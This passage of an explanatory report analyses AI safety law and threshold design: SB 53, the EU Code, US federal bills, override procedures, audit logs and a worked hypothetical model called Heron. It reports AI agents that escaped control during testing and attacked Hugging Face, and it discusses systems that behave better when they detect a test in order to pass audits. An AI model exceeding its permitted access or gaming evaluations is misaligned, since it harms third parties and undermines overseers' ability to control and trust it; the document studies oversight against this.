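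In September 2026 Google at first gave only limited access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, instead of releasing it to the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework treats a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, so restricting access can be a way to follow it. But under the framework Google could also have judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model to everyone, so the wording alone doesn't show whether Google restricted Argon because of the rule.

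### The EU Code and the law behind it

The EU Code comes closest to a mandatory pause with legal force. A company that signs may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then assess the risks again. Unlike Google's misuse safeguards, this condition also applies to training and internal use.

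The company still decides what "acceptable" means. It must define its risk tiers in advance, in measurable terms, and leave a margin for error, and it must normally bring in independent evaluators. By the time the model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it went ahead. The office can challenge the reasoning, but the company doesn't need its approval to start selling.

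Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It enforces the Act rather than the Code, so a company that departs from the Code could still avoid a fine by showing that it met the Act's requirements another way.

The largest possible fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If the company thinks releasing a model without a month's delay carries a 20 percent chance of the full fine, its expected fine is €120 million. It does better to wait if the delay would lose it €100 million. Under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, it would release the model even if it was certain to be fined.

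### How SB 53 makes a company answer for its own framework

California has no capability threshold of its own in SB 53, and no general duty to withhold a dangerous model. Staff of the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, in contrast to SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law's hold on a company's release decisions works in four steps:

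1. A large developer writes and publishes a framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews both before it deploys a model.
2. The company must implement the framework.
3. If the company fails to comply with its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.
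4. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Suppose Heron's company has published a promise to withhold any model that solves 60 percent of the tasks, and it releases Heron even though Heron reached that score. Before SB 53, critics could complain. Now the attorney general can take the company to court and seek a penalty for breaking a rule it adopted voluntarily, although legislators never had to decide which score is dangerous.

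Under step 4, the company could still release Heron on 1 June if it moved the trigger to 70 percent on 31 May, and it could wait until the end of June to publish the change. But leaving the old promise on its website until then might breach a separate ban on misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An analysis from the California Legislature lists the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and an exemption for false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators also removed a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

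The attorney general may therefore depend on insiders to learn that a verdict was softened. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, so an outside tester who objects to a changed score has less protection than an employee who does the same.

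The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 at first went further, prohibiting companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law is stricter than California's in one respect, because it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than 15 days.

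### Whether the law rewards vaguer promises

A penalty for breaking its own promises gives a company a reason to promise less. A court can check a promise to withhold any model that scores above 60 percent by comparing the score with the release date. But if the company promises to withhold any model whose risk is "unacceptable", the attorney general has to prove that it didn't really find the risk acceptable. Google's framework contains many phrases that, like "unacceptable", depend on the company's own judgment.

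The size of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose that a company expects to depart from its framework in one launch out of five, and that the attorney general would win 80 percent of cases over a specific promise and 10 percent over a vague one.

| Largest penalty | Expected penalty per launch, specific promise | Expected penalty per launch, vague promise | Gain from being vague |
|---|---|---|---|
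| $1 million | $160,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| $600 million | $96 million | $12 million | $84 million |

California's penalty is so small that it gives a company earning more than $500 million a year little reason either to obey a specific promise or to avoid making one. A penalty large enough to change a release decision would also be large enough to change how the company's lawyers draft the framework. Lawsuits and bad publicity could add to both effects.

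The timing of recent revisions doesn't settle whether this has happened. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change a year earlier, about seven months before the law was enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and Anthropic gave other reasons for it. Google's version 3.1, published in April 2026, is loosely worded, but it also added a set of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, and a stronger security standard. Changes in both directions are weak evidence for either view.

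Instead of weakening its main policy, a company could keep its specific promises there as voluntary commitments and use more cautious wording in a separate framework that the law enforces. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document about legal compliance. The voluntary policy would still guide staff and inform the public, but breaking it might not count as failing to comply with the framework.

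The argument is therefore sound about the incentive, though nobody has shown that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. One remedy is to have an outsider judge the framework itself. According to the opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require the biggest developers to do this. A licensed independent organisation would decide whether the framework, followed as written, is enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. A promise too vague to apply should fail that test. But the developer would hire the organisation, so its independence would matter as much as it does for Heron's testers.

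### Approval before release and the power to block

In early December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing.

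| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests the model** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| **What a developer needs before release** | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Approval | Compliance with the government's safety standards |
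| **If the government does nothing** | The model goes out | The model stays back | The model may go out if it meets the standards |

Heron could not be released on 1 June under the MONITOR Act unless someone had approved it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless someone had stopped it. Both bills let the government halt a dangerous model, but they lead to opposite results when the regulator is slow, understaffed or unaware of the problem.

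Suppose a regulator receives 100 models, of which ten are dangerous, and can review only 60 in time. If the other 40 are typical, four of them are dangerous. With the values used for Heron (L = 8 and C = 1), holding those 40 back prevents a loss of 32 and causes a loss of 36, so a power to block does slightly better than requiring approval. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, holding the 40 back would prevent a loss of 64 and cause a loss of 32, so requiring approval would be clearly better. The two rules again break even when 11 percent of the models are dangerous.

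A developer that needs approval wants the review to finish and has to provide convincing evidence, while one that can release unless stopped benefits from a slow review, and the regulator may never learn that a verdict was softened. But an approval system with too few reviewers can keep safe models off the market for months, which hurts small companies most.

A separate bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Under OpenAI's rule for monitoring alerts, by contrast, a missed deadline pauses the activity.

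The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. As introduced, it would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for not complying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have overridden some state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The version Trahan summarized in November would let stronger state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

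The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three in regulating development. It would let a federal body hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, under which the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

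Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The judge would have to find an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This standard would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it is also lax towards them, and Anthropic, which wrote it, is one of the companies it would restrain.

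### Enforcement so far

The US government has already restricted AI models without any of these bills. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to submit advanced models for voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Anthropic halted access to two models because of export controls, which covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

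That halt shows how quickly a government can act on a model already in use. But the government had not published what would trigger such a halt. Five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked it to explain its policy. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the current practice into law.

In the most relevant court case, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is about how OpenAI contained and monitored models during testing, not about releasing a model after a bad result.

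Bonta did not base the suit's two claims on SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets them out:

- **Unfair competition:** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
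- **Public nuisance:** The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing threatened a considerable number of people, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

Like SB 53, the unfair competition claim compares a company's public promises with its conduct, so a vague promise would again be harder to use against the company. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so even a company that had published nothing could face it. This limits how much vague wording can protect a company.

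The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The other remedies could matter far more, because Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

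OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the claims. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for these models by early December, and New York's law has not taken effect.

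## Setting AI evaluation and deployment thresholds when adherence is uncertain

Laws such as SB 53 hold companies to the policies they have written, but most of those policies leave important choices open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was 34 percent, for Anthropic's old policy. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would have scored 54 percent. The scores cover only the written policies, not whether companies followed them. Most of the policies used wording such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release.

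A company that wants a firmer rule has to decide which test results trigger it, what must happen then, who may make exceptions and how to record what happened. It should make these choices assuming that its leaders will sometimes act late or not at all.

### From an acceptable risk to a danger level

The company first has to decide which score would mean real danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

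Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to help choose capability thresholds. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

For Heron, the company might accept at most a 1 in 100 chance per year that someone uses the model for an attack causing over $1 billion in damage. If it expects 20 groups to try each year, each group's chance of success must be no more than about 1 in 2,000. If experts judge that a model solving 74 percent of the tasks would give a group that chance, 74 percent is the danger level, the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards.

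A risk threshold makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards, because the company has already said how much risk is too much. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives staff a reason to produce low estimates. For example, if someone argues that only ten groups will try, the acceptable chance of success for each doubles to 1 in 1,000, which raises the danger level. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them automatically.

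Companies have been slow to say how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on this point, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. The EU Code requires companies to define their risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this should prevent them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

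### A safety margin below the danger level

A trigger set at the danger level goes off too late, because the model may keep improving between tests and while the company responds. Let g be the monthly rise in scores, in points, T the months between tests, and D the months until the required action takes effect.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger in one test. The next test raises the alarm T months later, and the action takes effect D months after that. The score has by then risen by g(T + D), so the company needs

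trigger ≤ danger level − g(T + D)

Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, the company tests every six weeks, and the required safeguards take two months to build. The margin is 4 × (1.5 + 2), or 14 points. With a danger level of 74, the trigger must be 60 or lower. Heron's company set it at 60.

Each month cut from testing or responding lets the company set the trigger 4 points higher. If the company prepares most of the safeguards in advance and needs only two weeks to finish them, the margin falls to 8 points and the trigger can rise to 66. A higher trigger causes fewer false alarms, which may make leaders more willing to act on it.

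D should be the time the company actually takes rather than the time it plans to take. If the chief executive usually orders a second round of tests lasting five weeks, the score rises by almost 5 more points, so the trigger has to drop to about 55.

Compensating for ignored alarms requires a much larger margin. Suppose leaders act on 60 percent of alarms, and each new test gives them another, independent chance to act. The chance that they have acted passes 95 percent only at the fourth alarm. That alarm comes four and a half months after the first, and the score rises 18 points in that time, so the trigger would have to be 42. Even that is optimistic, because leaders who ignored one alarm will probably ignore the next for the same reason. A trigger that low would also cause many more false alarms, which could reduce adherence further.

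Google DeepMind uses the same basic idea for its alert thresholds. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. Its framework gives no formula or size for the buffer, so outsiders can't check whether it is large enough.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. This forecast is in effect an estimate of g. If companies published it, outsiders could compare it with later results.

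### Uneven progress and noisy scores

Scores that rise by an average of 4 points a month may still make large jumps. Suppose they rose by 14 points in a typical three-and-a-half-month period, but by 25 in the worst one on record. A company that wants to be ready for another jump of that size needs a trigger of 49.

Testing at fixed time intervals is also risky if the company speeds up training. Under the EU Code, companies run lighter tests at points they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. If a company tests after every fixed amount of computing, doubling the speed of training doubles how often it tests. Google DeepMind also checks versions of a model for a meaningful rise in ability after post-training, the later stage in which developers refine its behaviour. With either method, a jump in ability goes undetected until the next check.

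Scores also vary by chance. If Heron can solve 60 percent of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 points. To have no more than about a 5 percent chance of missing such a model, the company must set the trigger at 52. With 400 tasks, the typical error falls by half, and a trigger of 56 is low enough. Adding tasks is therefore another way to reduce false alarms without raising the chance of missing a dangerous model.

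The company can't determine from statistics whether a 5 percent chance of a miss is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the EU AI Act in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. The Act requires high-risk systems, which would probably include AI for detecting skin cancer, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it doesn't give a number. The researchers argue that a system replacing dermatologists' check-ups would need to outperform dermatologists, while a less accurate one might be good enough to assist general practitioners. Developers must also decide how much of the range of plausible scores has to be on the acceptable side of the threshold.

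Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show in a legal analysis that the Act leaves these choices open. They recommend that developers document the reasons for each choice. This would make it harder to change a threshold quietly, but they did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

The margin formula also assumes that the test measures the right ability and that the safeguards work. The EU Code requires a wider margin that accounts for gaps in the evaluations and the chance that safeguards fail, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

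### A hard stop, a default with a deadline, or two tiers

A mandatory rule formally forbids open overrides, but it also blocks some safe models. Leaders who find it too strict may break it, rewrite it or pressure the testers.

A default with a deadline, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts, withholds the model unless someone justifies an exception in time. It is meant to counter delay, but it fails if exceptions become routine.

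A company can also set a presumptive rule at a lower trigger and a mandatory one at a higher trigger. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach by British nuclear regulators, who treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the expense would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

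The table compares the three forms using the earlier counts for 1,000 models and the same values of L and C. As before, leaders follow 90 percent of correct alarms if their overrides are well informed and 40 percent if their overrides are poorly informed. In both cases they follow 30 percent of false alarms. The table assumes leaders always obey a hard stop.

| Rule | Value with well-informed overrides | Value with poorly informed overrides |
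|---|---|---|
| Hard stop at 60 | 550 | 550 |
| Default at 50 | 594 | 234 |
| Default from 50, hard stop from 70 | 611 | 491 |

The default can start at 50, which is stricter than would suit a hard stop, because overrides remove some of the extra false alarms. Above 70, 57 percent of alarms are correct, so even well-informed overrides do more harm than good. They release about 32 safe models but also six dangerous ones, and releasing a dangerous model is eight times as bad as withholding a safe one. The two-tier rule is therefore slightly better than the default alone if leaders use their discretion well, and much better if they don't.

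If overrides are poorly informed, the two-tier rule is worth less than a hard stop that leaders always obey. But if leaders obey the hard stop at 60 only 70 percent of the time, its value falls to 385. They might obey the hard stop at 70 more often because more of its alarms are correct. If they obey it 90 percent of the time, the two-tier rule is worth 567 with well-informed overrides and 447 with poorly informed ones.

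The two triggers also allow different response times. At the lower one, the company starts building safeguards, which takes two months, and begins testing every two weeks instead of every six. At the upper one, it only has to stop, which it can do in two weeks. The upper margin is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 4 points, plus about 4 more for noise in a 400-task test. With a danger level of 74, the upper trigger is 66 and the lower one, also after allowing for noise, is 56.

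Using two tiers creates pressure to keep scores below the upper trigger, since a verdict of 65 can be overridden but one of 66 can't. An outside evaluator should therefore settle any dispute about scores close to that trigger. Having two levels also doesn't guarantee that the upper one is mandatory. Google DeepMind has Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, but both are presumptive because it may accept the remaining risk at either level.

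### An override with an expiry date

A presumptive rule needs a procedure for exceptions, or its default will be as easy to set aside as Kentucky's. One possible procedure has four requirements.

| Requirement | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named approver with no stake in the launch | An exception for which nobody is responsible | The chief executive replaces the approver |
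| Written reasons, including a fact that others can check and the test did not cover | Overrides that only disagree with the test | Staff learn which phrases win approval |
| An expiry date | A temporary exception that becomes permanent | The approver renews it automatically |
| Notice to an outside body within three days | Secret overrides | The outside body has no power to respond |

The first three are close to rules in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system. *R-BED* requires every exception to have a recorded rationale, an approver and an expiry date. When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the approver must not be the person responsible for the evaluation or the business. An exception also leaves the evidence unchanged, so the record still shows that the model crossed the trigger, and nobody can get an override by relabelling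 the verdict.

R-BED has five possible decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop. "Restrict" is the most useful here, because it allows partial use without treating the danger as resolved. But limiting the number of users isn't enough if the possible harm is severe. If Heron's sixty trial customers could all use it to attack other companies, cutting the trial to eight customers would still leave eight possible attackers. A control outside the model must also block the harm, and there must be evidence that it works.

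The margin formula can be used to set the exception's expiry date. Heron's score of 64 is 10 points below the danger level. With 4 points set aside for noise, the remaining 6 will last a month and a half at the usual rate of progress. Ending the exception takes two weeks, so the exception should last no longer than one month.

Srivastava has not shown that these rules improve decisions. The main example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and the article lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether the rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported. The article uses standard statistics, under which a company can be 95 percent confident that a control's failure rate is below 10 percent if it never fails in 29 independent attempts to defeat it. The company needs 299 attempts without a failure to put the rate below 1 percent and 2,995 to put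 it below 0.1 percent. The attempts must resemble those the control will face in use, which is hard to ensure when attackers are inventive.

### Approvals that lapse

Approvals, like exceptions, can go out of date. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract" for AI systems. A company would claim, for example, that an exact combination of model, prompts and tools fails in fewer than 5 percent of cases across a stated mix of uses. The claim would expire on a fixed date, or sooner if monitoring raised an alarm or the company changed the system. A named fallback, such as human staff, would then take over.

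Such a contract addresses delay because approval ends if no one acts. But the fallback has its own drawbacks. If a system starts to fail in 8 percent of tasks and the fallback fails in 1 percent, switching avoids 7 failures per 100 tasks, which is worthwhile only if the fallback's extra burden is smaller than the benefit of avoiding those failures. As deVadoss proves, a regulator who counts only failures will always favour the switch, however great the burden.

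The article also covers AI systems that behave better when they recognise a test. In one calculation, a system fails in 6 percent of real tasks, above a 5 percent limit. If it recognises every test task and fails 60 percent less often on those tasks, it passes a 400-task audit 74 percent of the time. The remedy is for an auditor to commit in advance to a secret random sample of real tasks and judge the results afterwards. The system then passes only 0.2 percent of the time. An auditor can do this only when the system is already in use, so the method suits Heron's trial better than a capability test run before anyone has access. The method fails if the company controls how the auditor judges the results.

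Another problem is that repeated testing makes a bad system more likely to pass. If a bad system has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, a company that tries five times has a 23 percent chance of at least one pass. Halving the permitted error rate at each new attempt keeps the overall chance below a fixed limit, but the tests become so demanding that good systems fail too. In a simulation of 24 attempts, the halving rule approved only 21 percent of acceptable systems, compared with 94 percent when the standard stayed the same.

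These results are mathematical proofs under stated assumptions and calculations about invented systems. The article's legal proposals are separate from these results. For instance, deVadoss suggests that using a system after its approval expires should count as a breach of the company's duty of care, without further argument about whether the company acted reasonably. Regulations would first have to require such approvals, and courts would have to accept that using a system without a current one is a breach.

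### A log of verdicts, actions and delays

Nobody can estimate adherence from press releases. A company would need to make a log entry for every test, including those that raised no alarm, with at least these items:

- the exact version of the model and of the rule
- the date of the test, the first score and every later correction
- the verdict, and who reported it
- the required action and its deadline
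- what the company did, when it finished and what it left undone
- any override, with its approver, reasons and expiry date
- any later evidence about whether the alarm was correct

Readers can use these entries to calculate what share of alarms led to the full action and what share did so on time. Keeping the first score lets readers count the verdicts that were softened from above the trigger to below it. Keeping the version of the rule lets them see which rules the company rewrote after an alarm. The EU Code already requires a changelog explaining how and why a company updated its framework.

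A dishonest company could leave out the embarrassing entries. To make that harder, the testing software could send the first score to the company and an outside body at the same time.

Outsiders could also check the log. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent firm assess whether a company follows its own policy. They cite research in other fields finding that people tend to perform better when they expect an audit. In their most thorough version, reviewers would interview staff and examine technical systems every 12 months, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

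An annual review could come too late to affect a launch, and employees may be guarded with reviewers. Reviewers may also misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A compliance review also doesn't establish that the policy is good, since a company that followed a trigger of 95 would pass.

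Even an accurate and complete log provides little evidence about a company's adherence rate when there have been few alarms. The next table shows the lowest adherence rate still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, for a company that has followed every alarm so far.

| Alarms, all followed | Adherence could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |

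With about three alarms a year, a company would need to act on every alarm for almost ten years to show that its adherence was above 90 percent, and its leaders and rules would probably change in that time. Selective adherence is harder to measure because the company has to count correct and false alarms separately. If two of five alarms were correct and leaders acted on both, their true rate of adherence to correct alarms could still be as low as 22 percent.

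Combining several companies' logs would give a larger sample, but the average might not be accurate for any of them. An outside evaluator could also collect data through drills, by triggering a practice alarm without warning and timing how long the company takes to cut off access. A drill would reveal forgotten customers and slow procedures, but not whether the chief executive would give up a real launch.

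### Heron goes through the procedure

Suppose that in January Heron's company publishes a two-tier rule based on a 400-task test, with a danger level of 74 and triggers at 56 and 66. The company names the chair of the board's risk committee as the person who can approve exceptions. It also requires that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to defeat its safeguards succeed. An outside evaluator will test this, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the safeguards over all attempts.

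On 1 April, Heron solves 55 percent of the tasks, which triggers no alarm. Six weeks later, on 13 May, it solves 256 of the 400, or 64 percent. The 9-point rise exceeds the expected 6, but the difference could be noise, so the company keeps its estimate of g. The verdict is "lower threshold crossed". The launch planned for 1 June is off, and the company must end access for the sixty trial customers within three days unless the approver grants an exception.

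The next day, a tester reports that 48 of the tasks Heron solved were faulty. Without them, the score is 208 out of 352, or 59 percent. The outside evaluator then checks the tasks Heron failed and finds 12 more faulty ones, which raises the score to 208 out of 340, or 61 percent. Checking only the solved tasks had made Heron look less capable than it was. All three scores are above the trigger and go into the log.

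The chief executive asks for permission to launch anyway because the model is "probably safe". The approver refuses because the claim adds nothing that anyone can check. A second, more specific request covers eight customers who are in the middle of repairing serious flaws and need Heron to finish. The evaluator confirms this and tries 299 times to use Heron on someone else's code. A control on the company's servers blocks every attempt. The approver lets the eight customers keep access until 12 June and notifies an outside body. Meanwhile, the company starts building safeguards for a wider release.

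The company continues training Heron and tests it again on 27 May, with new tasks in place of the faulty ones. Heron solves 67 percent, above the upper trigger. The company must now stop training it and end all outside access within two weeks, including for the eight customers. It does both on 5 June. Two customers have not finished their repairs, so their flaws stay open longer. A presumptive rule might have spared them this, but it would also have let the chief executive ask for more exceptions.

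The safeguards are ready on 13 July. To stay within the 5 percent limit on error, the evaluator allows a 2.5 percent chance of a wrong pass in the first round, which requires 368 attempts without a success. One attempt succeeds, so the safeguards fail the test. After the company fixes the weakness, the second round has a stricter limit of 1.25 percent and requires 437 attempts without a success. All 437 fail, and the company releases Heron on 24 August, twelve weeks late.

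The result still depends on the danger level chosen in January. If the true level was 58, the trial customers had a dangerous model by the time of the first alarm, and following the rule perfectly would not have prevented that. The log can't reveal such a mistake unless someone later traces harm to Heron. It does record how the company responded:

| | Alarm of 13 May | Alarm of 27 May |
|---|---|---|
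| Verdict | Lower threshold crossed | Upper threshold crossed |
| Required action | Cancel the launch, and end trial access by 16 May | Stop training and end all outside access by 10 June |
| Exception | Eight customers, until 12 June | None allowed |
| Action taken | Launch cancelled on 13 May, and 52 customers cut off on 18 May | Both steps finished on 5 June |
| On time | No, two days late | Yes |

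The company took both required actions, but only one on time. At 95 percent confidence, its true rate of acting on time could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent.
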